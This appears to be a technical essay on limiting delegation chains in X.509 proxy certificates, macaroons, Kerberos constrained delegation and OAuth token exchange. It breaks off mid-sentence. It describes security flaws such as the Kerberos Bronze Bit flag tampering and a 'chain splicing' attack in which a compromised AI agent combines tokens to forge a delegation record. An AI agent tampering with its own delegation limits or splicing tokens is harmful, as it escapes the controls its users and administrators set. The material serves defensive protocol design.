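Tuecke and colleagues finished the standard for proxy certificates in 2004, five years after the SPKI group had explained its choice, and kept an integer. A proxy certificate lets a user or program delegate without a CA. Its name is its signer's name with one component added, and its holder can use it to sign only further proxy certificates. Its cA field must never be true, so the path length limit for CAs can't apply to it, and proxies have a separate field called pCPathLenConstraint.

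The path-length field in a proxy certificate states how many more proxy certificates may follow it in the chain. If the value is 0, the holder cannot sign any. If the issuer leaves the field out, there is no limit, and the user's ordinary certificate never sets one. A 0 is stricter here than in a CA certificate, where it still allows the CA to sign certificates for websites and users. CA limits also exempt self-issued certificates, whose issuer and subject names match, but a proxy certificate can't qualify because its name is always one component longer than its signer's.

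Steve, the engineer with the file transfers, has a chain of three proxies: one for the program on his laptop, one for the transfer service and one for a storage host. The chain works if he sets the depth limit in the laptop's proxy to 2, but with a limit of 1 the verifier rejects the storage host's proxy. The laptop's proxy is a temporary key on a laptop, which is the extra level that the SPKI group had worried about. Steve could easily foresee that level because every job began with a laptop proxy.

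Tuecke and colleagues wanted the number to limit the damage from a stolen key. A proxy's key is easier to steal than the user's main key because it often sits in an ordinary file protected only by file system permissions, while the main key may be kept on a smartcard. The issuer can restrict the proxy's lifetime, its uses, the actions it covers and the number of proxies that may follow it in the chain.

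Their example for the depth limit is a service that starts computing jobs and accepts a request only if the requester can delegate a proxy to it. If an attacker breaks into a running job and steals a proxy with a limit of 0, the attacker cannot delegate to another job starter, and so cannot start more jobs elsewhere in the user's name. The user can arrange this in advance by choosing the right number at the top of the chain. With a flag, the user would have to rely on the job starter to turn the flag off.

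The protection works only if the job starter requires a delegated proxy. The limit makes no difference at a file server that accepts the stolen proxy directly. The attacker can also give others copies of the key without adding a hop. An earlier draft, *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Proxy Certificate Profile* (Tuecke, Engert and colleagues, 2002), contains an example of this. A delegates a proxy to B, but C gets hold of it and uses it to delegate to D. E gets hold of D's proxy and uses it to delegate to F, and G then uses F's proxy. The chain has three proxies but involves seven parties.

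The 2002 draft had an optional extension that would have recorded recipients B, D and F, but not C or E. Tuecke and colleagues left it out of the final standard because they could not agree on what it should record. A verifier can still count the proxies in a chain.

The final standard also narrowed who could set a limit. The draft allowed the field in the user's ordinary certificate as well as in proxies, so a CA could have capped or forbidden delegation by that user. The 2004 text allows it only in proxies, which leaves the decision to the user and to whoever holds a proxy further down the chain.

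Proxies had no standard revocation mechanism, though Tuecke and colleagues suggest that users could revoke them with the tools used for ordinary certificates. SPKI certificates could require an online check, so an issuer could withdraw a permission before it expired. The lack of a standard way to revoke proxies may be part of the reason the grid designers kept a depth limit, although they do not say so. Expiry still limited how long a thief could use a stolen proxy. Every certificate in the chain has to be valid at the moment of use, so any proxies the thief signs stop working when the stolen one expires.

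### What happened in use

*X.509 Proxy Certificates for Dynamic Delegation* (Welch, Foster and colleagues, 2004) describes experience with proxies in the Globus Toolkit, the software behind most computing grids at the time. These proxies lasted eight hours by default. Nobody had implemented revocation, and Welch and colleagues did not think it urgent, because a stolen proxy would soon expire.

Most proxies carried all of the user's rights, even though attenuation was the more precise control. The standard let an issuer attach a detailed policy, such as permission to read one file, but the receiving program had to understand and enforce it. The security library that checked the certificate usually had no way to check whether the program could do so. Welch and colleagues tried to fix this by letting programs declare which policies they supported, but this required changes to each program, so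 they made little use of restricted proxies.

It is unclear whether users set the depth limit any more often than they restricted their proxies in other ways. Welch and colleagues explain the field but do not report how often anybody set it. OpenSSL's instructions include a sample proxy with a limit of 1, so anybody who copied it would have set a limit without thinking about it, but this is weak evidence about real grids. Since the default was no limit and users rarely applied other restrictions, most of them probably left the field out. If so, nearly all the protection came from the eight-hour lifetime.

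Key generation also limited the width of proxy trees in practice. The recipient of each new proxy generates a key pair, which took 1.35 seconds for a 2,048-bit key on the 2.8 GHz Pentium 4 that Welch and colleagues tested. The 155 credentials of the smaller tree would have taken three and a half minutes of processor time, and the 127,550 of the larger one about two days. Welch and colleagues considered the delay a nuisance and thought attackers might exploit it by flooding a server with delegations. The Globus Toolkit had already moved to smaller keys to reduce the delay.

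### Macaroons and Biscuit

Two later token formats have no depth limit. Researchers, most of them at Google, published one of these, macaroons, in 2014. A macaroon is a token with a list of conditions, or caveats, such as "read only" or "before noon". Any holder can add a caveat before passing the token on. The service that creates the macaroon computes a keyed hash, a short code that depends on both the data and a secret key. To add a caveat, the holder hashes it with the current code as the key and replaces the old code with the result. Later holders cannot remove the caveat, because they would have to reverse the hash to recover the old code. The service knows the original secret, so it can repeat all the steps and check every caveat.

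A service cannot work out the number of hops by counting caveats, because a holder can add three caveats and keep the macaroon, or pass it on without adding any.

Biscuit works in a similar way but uses public-key signatures, so a verifier needs only the issuer's public key. Each holder can append a signed block of further restrictions. The format has no field for a maximum depth, but a holder can seal a token by removing the key that the next block would need. Sealing resembles SPKI's flag but only stops later holders from narrowing the token further. They can still pass on a copy, which works just as well as the original.

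Both designs come close to the position of SPKI's no-control camp. If people will share their authority anyway, a designer can at least make it easy to share less of it.

### Who can foresee the chain?

A number suits a grantor who knows in advance how many delegations a task needs. Steve knows that his transfers take three hops, because the same software runs them every time. The Secretary of Defense can hardly know how many officers separate him from a particular soldier, and any number would be too low for one unit or needlessly high for another. Tuecke and colleagues recommend proxies partly because Steve need not know in advance which parties will take part, but they include an optional depth limit for users who do.

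With a flag, a grantor has to judge only the next recipient, as the Commerce Department would judge a manufacturer. This is much easier than choosing a number, but a grantor who answers yes has no further control over how long the chain becomes. Attenuation instead requires the grantor to predict which files, how much money and how many hours the task will need. The grid programmers found these needs hard to express even when they knew them.

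The verifier can also set the number. Tuecke and colleagues suggest that a highly secure resource might refuse proxies or accept only one level of delegation. Ron Rivest, a member of the SPKI group, had argued something similar about expiry: the verifier takes the risk of accepting a certificate, so the verifier should decide how much assurance it needs. A verifier can see the chain, so it doesn't have to predict how long it will be, and it can change its limit without asking anyone to sign new certificates. But it doesn't know the task. A storage host that normally receives chains of three proxies could reasonably set its limit at three, and it would then reject Steve's request if his company added a scheduler between his laptop and the transfer service.

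## How does Kerberos restrict onward delegation without counting hops?

Kerberos tickets carry yes/no flags, much like SPKI certificates, but since 2003 Windows has relied mainly on allow-lists to control which services may act for users. The lists addressed what administrators call the double hop problem.

Suppose Alice opens a sales report on her company's internal website. The web server has to get the figures from a database, which should release only those Alice may see. Her computer has sent the web server a ticket, but the KDC encrypted it with the web server's key, so the database cannot read it. The web server can log in to the database under its own name, but not under hers. The company could give the web server's account access to the whole database and rely on the website's code to hide what Alice shouldn't see, but then an intruder on the web server could read everything.

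### Forwarding the ticket-granting ticket

When Alice logs in, the KDC gives her computer a ticket-granting ticket (TGT). Her computer presents the TGT to the KDC whenever it needs a ticket to a particular service. The first solution to the double hop was to give the web server a TGT in Alice's name. Microsoft's *Protocol Overview* describes the exchange, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Alice's computer requests a TGT with the forwardable flag set.
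2. It uses that TGT to get an ordinary ticket to the web server and a second TGT for forwarding.
3. It sends the web server the ticket, the second TGT and the session key that belongs to the second TGT.
4. The web server presents the forwarded TGT to the KDC and requests a ticket to the database in Alice's name.
5. The KDC issues the ticket, which names Alice as the client and not the web server.

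The web server can repeat step 4 for any other service on the network, including Alice's mailbox and the payroll system. An intruder who takes over the web server can do the same for every user whose TGT the server holds. Microsoft calls this unconstrained delegation because it requires trusting the web server to delegate to any service.

The forwardable flag does not limit depth either. A forwarded TGT can itself be forwardable, so the web server could forward one to the database, and the database could forward one further. Neuman and colleagues specify that the KDC marks every ticket derived from a forwarded TGT, but the mark is a single bit that doesn't record the number of hops.

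Kerberos also has a proxiable flag. With a proxiable TGT, Alice's computer could get a ticket for only the database and hand it to the web server, which could then use no other service in her name. But her computer would need a list of the back-end services the website uses, and it usually doesn't have one. According to Microsoft's *Request Flags Details*, Windows clients never request proxiable tickets. They do forward TGTs, but only if the KDC has set another flag, OK-AS-DELEGATE. Administrators can therefore keep TGTs away from servers they distrust, but cannot control what a trusted server does with one.

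### S4U2self and S4U2proxy

Microsoft's *Windows Server 2003 Kerberos Extensions* lists two additions that let a web server act for Alice without her TGT. Constrained delegation lets a service obtain tickets in a user's name, but only for a chosen subset of other services. Protocol transition is for users who logged in another way, such as with a password on a web page, and so never sent the service a Kerberos ticket. MS-SFU, the technical specification, calls the request for constrained delegation S4U2proxy ("service for user to proxy") and the request for protocol transition S4U2self.

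In an S4U2proxy request, the web server sends the KDC its own TGT, which proves that it is the web server, and Alice's ticket to the web server, which serves as evidence that she logged in there. The KDC then takes these steps:

1. It checks its own signature on the privilege attribute certificate (PAC), the part of Alice's ticket that lists her groups and other authorization data.
2. It checks that her ticket is forwardable.
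3. It looks up the web server's account in Active Directory, the Windows database of users and services, and checks that the account's allow-list includes the database. Active Directory stores this list in an attribute named msDS-AllowedToDelegateTo.
4. It issues a ticket to the database in Alice's name and copies her authorization data into it.

The forwardable flag on a TGT lets Alice's computer pass her login to a server, but on her ticket to the web server, the flag lets the web server use that ticket as evidence.

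Microsoft states that the client, here Alice, neither requests nor controls the delegation and cannot detect that it has happened. With proxy certificates, Steve signs the first delegation himself, whereas here an administrator has decided in advance for everyone who uses the website. The web server chooses only when to make the request.

The ticket's authority also doesn't shrink at each hop. The KDC copies the authorization data unchanged, so the database receives a ticket for Alice with all her group memberships. The allow-list restricts which services the web server can access as Alice, but not what it can do there, and nothing in the exchange limits it to a single payment of 310 euros.

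The allow-list also restricts nothing if an administrator leaves unconstrained delegation switched on. When a Windows service needs to act for a user, its Kerberos software first looks for a forwarded TGT and tries S4U2proxy only if it finds none.

S4U2self requires more trust because the KDC relies solely on the web server's claim that Alice logged in. The web server names a user and receives a ticket to itself for that user, including authorization data. A dishonest web server could name the head of finance. The ticket is harmless as long as the web server can use it only to look up the user's permissions, so the KDC uses the forwardable flag to control whether the ticket can support an S4U2proxy request. Microsoft has the KDC set the flag if an administrator has marked the web server as trusted for protocol transition. If the web server lacks that mark and has an allow-list, the KDC leaves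 the flag off, and a later S4U2proxy request fails at step 2.

### Lists that the target's owner keeps

The 2003 list left every decision to a domain administrator and could not cross domains. According to Microsoft's *Appendix A*, Windows versions before Server 2012 required both services to be in the same domain, although the user could be in another. A company that had bought a competitor could not use S4U2proxy between its own web server and a database still in the competitor's domain.

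The newer form, in which the back-end service keeps the list, is called resource-based constrained delegation. Microsoft's *Using ServicesAllowedToReceiveForwardedTicketsFrom* describes the order of the checks. The KDC first looks at the web server's own list. If that list doesn't permit the request, the KDC responsible for the database compares the web server's identity and groups with the database's list, so one entry can admit a whole group of web servers. When the web server and the database are in different domains, the database's domain makes the decision, because its resources are at risk.

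FreeIPA, a free identity-management system for Linux networks, implements both kinds of list. By default, a service and the machine that hosts it may both edit the service's resource-based list, according to FreeIPA's design document *Constrained delegation for Kerberos services*. This is reasonable because the list restricts the service's callers, not the service itself. But it makes the right to edit an account much more sensitive, because anyone who can edit the file server's entry can decide who may connect to it as Alice.

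Resource-based delegation also treats protocol transition differently. The trusted-for-protocol-transition setting belongs to the front-end service, which the database's owner doesn't administer, so the KDC behaves as though the setting were always on. To compensate, it adds one of two markers to the ticket, showing whether the user proved their identity to an authentication authority or a service merely asserted it. The database's owner can use these markers in ordinary access rules, for example to refuse salary data to users whose identity was only asserted by a website.

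At first, resource-based delegation also accepted evidence tickets without the forwardable flag. Windows has required the flag by default since an update in March 2021, so most older descriptions are out of date on this point. Boukris (2021), in *[MS-SFU] Clarify the new NonForwardableDelegation flag*, tested the change and asked for corrections to the specification. In the same exchange, Microsoft engineer McCashland (2021) supplied new wording that requires the KDC to refuse a ticket that isn't forwardable.

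Boukris also found that a service with an empty allow-list of its own now receives forwardable tickets from S4U2self, whether or not an administrator has marked it as trusted. Such a service can reach only back ends configured to accept it, so forwardable tickets give it little extra access. Microsoft warns of a side effect for the web server. If it has even one entry in its own list and no permission for protocol transition, it loses protocol transition everywhere, including at a file server whose owner would have accepted it.

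### From web server to database to file server

The database keeps the sales report's attachments on a file server. A domain administrator has put the database on the web server's allow-list. The database's own allow-list is empty, but the file server's owner has admitted the database. Alice logs in with Kerberos and opens an attachment.

| KDC's check | Web server requests a ticket to the database | Database requests a ticket to the file server |
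|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Alice's ticket to the web server | Alice's ticket to the database |
| Is the KDC's signature intact? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the evidence forwardable? | Yes, because Alice's computer requested it that way | Yes, because the KDC set the flag when it granted the web server's request |
| Is the target on the requester's list? | Yes | No |
| Is the requester on the target's list? | Not needed | Yes |
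| Client named in the new ticket | Alice | Alice |
| Services recorded in the new ticket | Web server | Web server, database |

The database uses a ticket that the web server obtained through S4U2proxy as its evidence. This works because the KDC marks its reply as forwardable, as Microsoft's *S4U2proxy Example* (2014) specifies. Each ticket can then serve as evidence for the next request. Microsoft confirms that services can use S4U2proxy "multiple times in succession from service to service", and the specification gives no maximum.

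If the web server asked for a ticket to the file server directly, the KDC would refuse, because neither list contains that pair.

### How long can the chain become?

The allow-lists form a map of permitted steps, and a chain can follow any route on it. If the map has no loops, a chain can visit each service at most once, so *n* services allow at most *n* − 1 S4U2proxy requests in a row. If the database may also act for users at the web server, there is a loop, and the rules permit a chain of any length. The extra length is harmless in one respect, because repeating the loop adds no service that an administrator hadn't already listed.

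The lists also limit fan-out, which a depth limit does not. If an administrator has listed five targets for a web server, and no other service is configured to accept delegation from it, the server can reach only those five services in Alice's name. With a forwarded TGT, it could reach every service on the network.

However, nobody approves the whole route. The domain administrator approved the step from the web server to the database, and the file server's owner approved the step from the database to the file server. Neither necessarily knew that a visitor to the website could now cause the database to open files. When the KDC applies the file server's list, it checks only the database's identity, not how Alice's ticket reached the database. An intruder on the web server still cannot get a ticket to the file server, but can send requests to the database in Alice's name and hope that the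 database will fetch something useful while handling them.

The permission also covers every user and every purpose. A web server allowed to act for Alice at the database can act for the finance director there too, at any hour and for any query. FreeIPA's design includes an attribute that would limit which users a service can impersonate, but the developers have not implemented it.

The lists are manageable when services change slowly. Fifty services have 50 × 49 = 2,450 possible pairs, of which a company might need a few dozen. A standard FreeIPA installation needs only two, which let its web interface act for users at the directory server and at the Windows file-sharing service. FreeIPA's developers report that administrators rarely add more.

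### The record of services passed through

Each time the KDC grants an S4U2proxy request, it adds the requester's name to the new ticket. Microsoft defines the structure that holds the names, S4U_DELEGATION_INFO, which is part of the PAC. It has three fields:

- S4U2proxyTarget holds the name of the service that the ticket is for.
- S4UTransitedServices lists the services that have acted for the user so far.
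- TransitedListSize holds the number of names in that list.

For the first request in a chain, the KDC creates the S4U_DELEGATION_INFO structure and sets its size to 1. For each later request, according to Microsoft, it copies the structure from the evidence ticket, adds one to the size and adds the requester's name. Microsoft's *S4U_DELEGATION_INFO and Constrained Delegation* gives an example in which service A acts for a user at service B, B then acts for the user at C, and C does so at D. In the ticket to D, the structure lists A, B and C and has a size of 3.

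The size equals the delegation depth of the last service that acted for the user. In Alice's case it is 2 when the database contacts the file server. The KDC could therefore enforce a depth limit with one easy comparison, but the specification requires it only to increase the number. Its stated purpose is auditing, and in older versions of Windows Server the KDC's log entry for each ticket includes the list of transited services. The size is a 32-bit number that can count about four billion services, so the ticket would become unmanageably large long before the count reached that limit.

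The file server could set its own limit by reading the record and refusing a ticket with too many names. But the record has no equivalent of X.509's critical marking, so a service may ignore it, as Windows 2000 and Windows XP did.

A ticket with this record is partly impersonation and partly delegation, in the terms Jones and colleagues use for OAuth. The client field names only Alice, so a file server that reads only that field treats the request as hers. If it also reads the record, it can identify the web server and the database as acting for her.

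The delegation record omits some hops. It exists only for S4U2proxy, so a service that uses a forwarded TGT doesn't appear. If the database opens the attachment under its own account, the KDC receives an ordinary login from the database, without Alice's name or the web server's. An investigator would then have to match the database's own logs with the KDC's.

### Users whom no service may impersonate

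Administrators can exempt a user from delegation altogether by turning on the account setting "Account is sensitive and cannot be delegated" or by adding the user to the Protected Users group. According to Microsoft's *security focus analysing account is sensitive and cannot be delegated*, the setting stops trusted applications from forwarding the account's credentials to other computers or services. The security vendor Tenable's guide, *Dangerous Kerberos Delegation*, recommends one or the other for privileged accounts, since an attacker who compromises a server with delegation rights could otherwise reuse those accounts' credentials elsewhere.

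The exemption works through the forwardable flag. If a domain administrator with a protected account visits the website and the web server makes an S4U2self request, the KDC should return a ticket without the flag. The web server can look up the administrator's permissions but can't use the ticket to reach the database, so the chain stops after one hop. As a result, the sales report fails to load, which is one reason to give administrators a separate account for everyday work.

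This Windows setting is less fine-grained than SPKI's flag because it applies to a user at every service, while an issuer sets the SPKI flag separately for each certificate. An administrator has to enable the Windows setting.

Until 2021, resource-based delegation accepted tickets without the forwardable flag, so withholding the flag did not prevent this form of delegation. The specification contained a separate check on the user's account settings, which Boukris suggested removing once the flag became compulsory. That check apparently did not cover members of Protected Users, and Microsoft's security advisory, CVE-2020-16996, warned of a vulnerability affecting them. The March 2021 update required the flag in both forms of constrained delegation, though administrators can still turn the requirement off.

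### The flag that a service could change

By 2020 two protections depended on the forwardable flag: the veto for sensitive users and the rule that a service needs permission before using protocol transition to reach other services. Jake Karnes, a researcher at the security company NetSPI, found that a service could change the flag in a ticket addressed to itself. *Kerberos Bronze Bit Attack* describes the flaw, CVE-2020-17049.

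The cause is Kerberos's use of shared secrets. The web server and the KDC both have the key that encrypts the server's tickets, so the encryption can't prove to the KDC that the KDC wrote the contents. The KDC separately signed the user's authorization data in the PAC, but the forwardable flag was outside the signed part. A compromised service could therefore change the flag on a ticket that the KDC had issued as unfit for delegation, and the KDC would accept it.

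The designers of Windows had understood this danger twenty years earlier. Microsoft's *Why Authorization Data Is Signed*, written for Windows 2000, explains that someone could install a rogue service, decrypt a ticket addressed to it and add a privileged group to the user's list. The KDC therefore signed the list.

They probably overlooked the flag because it had been safe in TGTs. In ordinary forwarding, the KDC reads the forwardable flag in a TGT, which is encrypted with a key that only the KDC has. S4U2proxy made the KDC rely on the same flag in a service ticket, which the service can decrypt.

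Microsoft's *Kerberos KDC Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2020) rated the flaw 6.6 out of 10 and reported no known attacks when it was published that November. An attacker had to control a service with constrained delegation rights. The allow-list also continued to work, because it is stored in Active Directory, not in the ticket. A web server whose list contained only the database, and which no other back end had separately admitted, could impersonate protected users at the database but couldn't reach the payroll system.

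Microsoft fixed this by adding a second signature. The KDC now signs the whole ticket, including the flag, and stores the signature in the PAC, so when a service returns the ticket as evidence, the KDC can detect any change made by someone else. The first update, in November 2020, caused problems that a December update fixed. An April 2021 update removed the option to turn the signatures off, and from 13 July 2021, as Microsoft had announced, domain controllers (the Windows servers that run the KDC) refused tickets without them. Administrators who wanted to enforce this earlier had to wait at least a week after updating, until the old tickets had expired.

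A limit has to be protected from the party it limits. The holder of an X.509 certificate or SPKI certificate cannot change its path length or delegation flag, because the issuer signs it with a private key that the holder lacks. A Kerberos service could change the forwardable flag when the flag was protected only by a key the service held. A hop count in an AI agent's token would also be ineffective if the agent could edit it, however low the count started.

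### Changes since 2022

Signatures help only if every party checks them correctly, and researchers have kept finding gaps. Microsoft's *KB5020805* describes November 2022 updates for further weaknesses in the PAC signatures. Updates on 11 November 2025 fixed CVE-2025-60704, which CIRCL's *CVE-2025-60704 (GCVE-0-2025-60704)* (2025) lists as a missing cryptographic step.

Eliran Partush of the security company Silverfort found the 2025 flaw in both S4U2self and S4U2proxy. Silverfort's *You win some, you CheckSum* attributes it mainly to weak links between a request and the user named in it, and to poor checks on the KDC's replies. An attacker who already had access to the network and could intercept traffic could impersonate arbitrary users and eventually take control of the whole domain. The flaw, which had a severity rating of 7.5, was more serious than the one from 2020 because the attacker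 could change who the user was, not just whether a service could delegate for them.

The main Kerberos change of 2026 concerns encryption. Microsoft's *How to manage Kerberos KDC usage of RC4* tells administrators to look for services whose tickets still depend on RC4, an old cipher. Updates in April 2026 stopped the KDC from assuming that a service accepts RC4 unless an administrator has configured it. According to Microsoft, the July updates removed the option to reverse this. Stronger encryption makes it harder for an outsider to work out a service's key and forge its tickets, but it doesn't change which services may act for Alice or how many can do so in a row.

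## What does OAuth token exchange record about a chain, and does it limit it?

OAuth token exchange, like Microsoft's constrained delegation, sends every delegation through a central server, which can name earlier services in each new token. Jones and colleagues published the standard, RFC 8693, in January 2020. RFC 8693 defines a format for recording a chain but sets no limit on its length, and it requires services that receive these tokens to ignore most of the record when deciding whether to allow a request.

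### The request and the new token

Four parameters of a program's request to the authorization server matter for delegation:

- `subject_token` is a token for the person on whose behalf the program is asking. Every request must include one.
- `actor_token` is a token for the party that will act, usually the program itself. It is optional.
- `audience` names the service where the program intends to use the new token.
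- `scope` lists the permissions the program wants there.

The new token is often a JSON Web Token (JWT), a set of named fields, called claims, that the server signs. The `sub` claim names the subject, here Alice. The `aud` claim names the service that should accept the token, and the `act` claim names the party acting for Alice.

According to Jones and colleagues, a request without an actor token can produce only impersonation, not delegation. In their main worked example, a front-end service sends a user's token, without an actor token, and gets back one that works at a back-end service. The new token contains the user's name, the back end's address and one permission, but no `act` claim, so the back end can't tell from it that the front end took part. After a long series of such exchanges, the last token would contain no record of them. Even if a program sends an actor token, the server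 that issues the new token decides whether to name the actor in it.

### Alice's trip in nested claims

Suppose that Alice's bank and her three agents all use the same authorization server, and that it always records the actor. The chain then grows by one `act` claim per exchange:

1. The planning agent sends Alice's token as the subject token and its own as the actor token, and names the booking agent as the audience. The new token contains `"act": {"sub": "planning-agent"}`. The planning agent uses it to call the booking agent.
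2. The booking agent sends the token it has just received as the subject token, adds its own actor token and names the payment agent as the audience. The server makes the booking agent the current actor and moves the planning agent one level down: `"act": {"sub": "booking-agent", "act": {"sub": "planning-agent"}}`.
3. The payment agent does the same to get a token for the bank.

Without its dates, the last token looks like this:

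```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "aud": "https://bank.example.com",
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "pay-airline",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "booking-agent",
      "act": {
        "sub": "planning-agent"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` claim names the current actor, and the most deeply nested one names the first actor. There are three `act` claims, which matches the payment agent's delegation depth. An agent appears in these claims only if it requests its own token, so the bank, which only receives a token, doesn't appear.

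The Kerberos ticket that reached the file server had a similar list of services and a field giving the list's length. An OAuth token has no such field, so a bank that wanted to know the depth would have to count the levels.

### Earlier actors do not count for access

Jones and colleagues require a service to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when it decides whether to allow a request. Earlier actors "are informational only and are not to be considered in access control decisions".

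The bank may therefore check that Alice is a customer, that the payment agent may act for her and that the scope covers the payment. It may also log the other two agents. But if the bank learned that attackers controlled the booking agent, it would depart from the standard by refusing the payment because that agent appears in the token. A rule against tokens with more than two actors would also depart from the standard, because the bank would have to take the earlier actors into account to apply it.

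It is less clear whether the authorization server may count nested `act` claims. The restriction applies to "the consumer of a token", which could include a server that reads a subject token during an exchange. However, Jones and colleagues let the server refuse any request that is unacceptable under its policy, and a maximum depth seems an ordinary example of such a policy. A server that refused a fourth exchange would probably comply with the standard, but the standard sets no maximum depth and does not require servers to set one.

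### What ends a chain in practice

The server's policy is the main control, since the server must approve each hop. To apply that policy well, the server has to know which program is making the request. Jones and colleagues let each server's operator decide whether programs must authenticate, but warn that without authentication anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

The `may_act` claim is an allow-list inside the token. If Alice's token lists the planning agent in `may_act`, the server can refuse an exchange in which another agent is the actor. The claim covers one hop. In the standard's example, a user's token lists an administrator in `may_act`, and the token the server issues in exchange has an `act` claim for the administrator but no `may_act`. Jones and colleagues don't specify whether a missing claim forbids further delegation or leaves the decision to the server. For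 Alice to control the whole chain, the server would have to put a new `may_act` into every token and know in advance which agents she wanted.

A token meant for the booking agent won't work at the bank if the bank checks the token's `aud` claim. The claim restricts the next hop only if the server also checks, during the exchange, that the token was meant for the agent using it. Jones and colleagues do not spell out that check.

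Expiry is a weaker limit than it was for proxy certificates, because an OAuth server may give the new token a later expiry time than the old one. In the standard's delegation example, the new token expires 3,550 seconds (just under an hour) after the token it came from. If every exchange added an hour, a chain of agents could keep using Alice's authority for days after her original token expired. A server can prevent this by never issuing a token that outlasts the one it received, but the standard doesn't require this. The standard also has no general way to cancel the later tokens when somebody cancels the first.

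None of this limits fan-out. An exchange doesn't use up the old token, so the booking agent could exchange the same token ten times, once for each of ten payment agents. A program can also request one token for several services. It is then asking for every listed permission at every listed service, so three permissions at four services make twelve. The standard has an error code that a server can use when a program requests too many services at once, but none specifically for a chain that is too long.

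### When the same actor appears twice

A developer named Binula asked the OAuth mailing list whether servers should keep or merge duplicate actor identifiers in a token. In Binula's system, the duplicates appeared when an actor exchanged a token and then exchanged the result, for instance to change the audience or reduce the permissions. The second token listed the actor's identifier twice, one inside the other.

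The standard doesn't answer this. The only error that anybody has formally reported in it, by Estum (2023), in *RFC Errata*, concerns client authentication.

Whether the server keeps duplicates matters if a limit counts actors. Suppose the booking agent gets a token that covers both changing a reservation and paying for it, then exchanges it for one that covers only paying. If the server keeps duplicates, the bank's token will list four actors, and a limit of three will block the trip even though only three agents took part. The booking agent would hit the limit because it passed on less authority, which is what a security designer wants it to do. X.509 avoids a similar problem by exempting self-issued certificates from its limit.

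A server should merge only neighbouring entries for the same actor. If the payment agent delegates back to the booking agent, the booking agent's second appearance is a real hop, and dropping it would hide a loop. The server also has to decide when two entries are the same actor. Jones and colleagues note that identifying an actor may take both the issuer's name and the subject's, because two issuers can use the same subject name. A large service may also run hundreds of copies of one agent, each with its own identifier, which will look like separate actors unless the server can link those identifiers to one agent. It seems best to merge neighbours for the count and keep the duplicates in the log.

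### Chain splicing

Chiradeep Chhaya (2026) reported a more serious problem to the same list in February. The attached write-up, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, argues that an attacker can get a server to sign a record of a chain that never happened. Chhaya worked on it with the AI systems Claude and Gemini. The argument is based on the text of the standard, and the write-up reports no attack on a running server.

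The attack uses the two tokens in an exchange request. Suppose attackers control Alice's booking agent. An invoice agent works for Bob and has no connection to Alice.

1. The planning agent calls the booking agent as usual, with a token that names Alice as the subject and the planning agent as the actor.
2. The booking agent obtains a valid token that identifies the invoice agent. It might find one in a shared log, or the invoice agent might be in on the attack and hand one over.
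3. The booking agent sends the server Alice's token as the subject token and the invoice agent's as the actor token.
4. The server checks each token separately, finds both genuine and issues a new one. It names the invoice agent as acting for Alice, with the planning agent before it.

The planning agent never delegated anything to the invoice agent. The booking agent, which arranged all this, isn't in the record.

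The server's signature limits the attack. The booking agent can't move a step from one token to another, because any change to a token would invalidate its signature. It can choose which two genuine tokens to submit, so it controls only the newest step. The earlier steps come unchanged from Alice's token. The write-up's summary, in which an attacker recombines steps from several tokens, therefore makes the attack sound broader than it is.

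The write-up lists five conditions, all of which must hold:

- The system uses nested `act` claims for chains of several hops.
- An attacker controls an agent that takes part in more than one chain.
- That agent can submit a subject token and an actor token from different chains.
- The server doesn't check that the two belong together.
- Somebody uses the recorded history for more than plain logging, for example to assign blame in an audit or to judge how far a request is from its human origin.

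The fourth condition is the important one. The standard permits it because the server must validate each token but doesn't have to compare them. A server could stop the theft case by requiring the actor token to belong to the program making the request, since the booking agent can't authenticate as the invoice agent with only a copied token.

The fifth condition seems too strict, because in one of the write-up's scenarios the attack works even though the service follows the standard and ignores the history. Two companies, Acme and Globex, share a storage service. A spliced token names Acme as the subject and Globex's agent as the current actor, and the service opens Acme's files because it checks the subject.

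If the invoice agent cooperated, it is also debatable whether the record is false, because the booking agent did pass Alice's authority to the invoice agent. The server's mistakes were to allow this without checking whether Alice or anyone else had approved it, and to leave the booking agent out of the record.

Splicing also makes a hop count unreliable. Alice's authority passed through three hops, from Alice to the planning agent, then to the booking agent, then to the invoice agent, but the token lists two actors. The write-up recommends a maximum depth of three to five levels to give attackers fewer opportunities. That limit would not have stopped any of the write-up's examples, because every spliced chain in them has only two actors.

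### Replies from the mailing list

Ayesha Dissanayaka, who was working on a related draft, agreed that the standard has a gap and suggested requiring the audience of the subject token to match the subject of the actor token. Under that rule, the server would refuse to combine Alice's token with the invoice agent's token, because Alice's was meant for the booking agent.

Chiradeep thought this the right check but pointed out ways around it. A token may have no audience, or several. An agent running as many copies may present one copy's identifier when the token names the whole service. The booking agent could also ask the server for a token meant for the invoice agent, and the two tokens would then match. Comparing names can't tell the server whether the booking agent may delegate to the invoice agent at all, so the server has to decide that separately.

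Dissanayaka opposed listing every permitted agent in `may_act` at the start. A planning agent may not know which other agents it needs until partway through the task, and listing every possibility would make the token huge. The SPKI designers had made a similar objection to hop counts. Dissanayaka proposed having the server check each new agent when it is needed, and asking the user in risky cases.

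Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services was more sceptical. Chiradeep had cited a critical 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID as a precedent, and Lombardo answered that its causes were unsigned tokens and a missing check on which customer a token belonged to. Lombardo thought it was up to the server to judge the risk of each exchange, and that no single rule would suit everyone, so Lombardo supported more guidance but not more requirements. Lombardo wanted a separate document to define a standard way to record a chain of actors, but did not expect every server to use it, since the record reveals past interactions.

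Chiradeep conceded the point about Entra ID and made a smaller request: "Just name the attacks". Chiradeep knew of no mainstream server that checks whether a chain is consistent, and argued that this was because nobody had told the developers to check. That is plausible, but Chiradeep offered no survey of servers to support it. Both agreed that a fix belonged outside RFC 8693 and pointed to *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (2025), a draft that lets a user approve a specific AI agent. Chiradeep noted that it handled a single hop well but did not yet cover longer chains.

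### Actor chains that later services can check

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) propose a more complete fix in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. A token that follows their draft contains a claim naming one of six profiles, each of which combines one of two kinds of evidence with one of three levels of disclosure. This claim changes the meaning of the nested `act` claims, so that recipients may use whatever part of the chain they can see to decide on access.

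In the three "declared" profiles, the authorization server vouches for the chain. These work as long as no agent conspires with its own authorization server. In the three "verified" profiles, each actor also signs its step:

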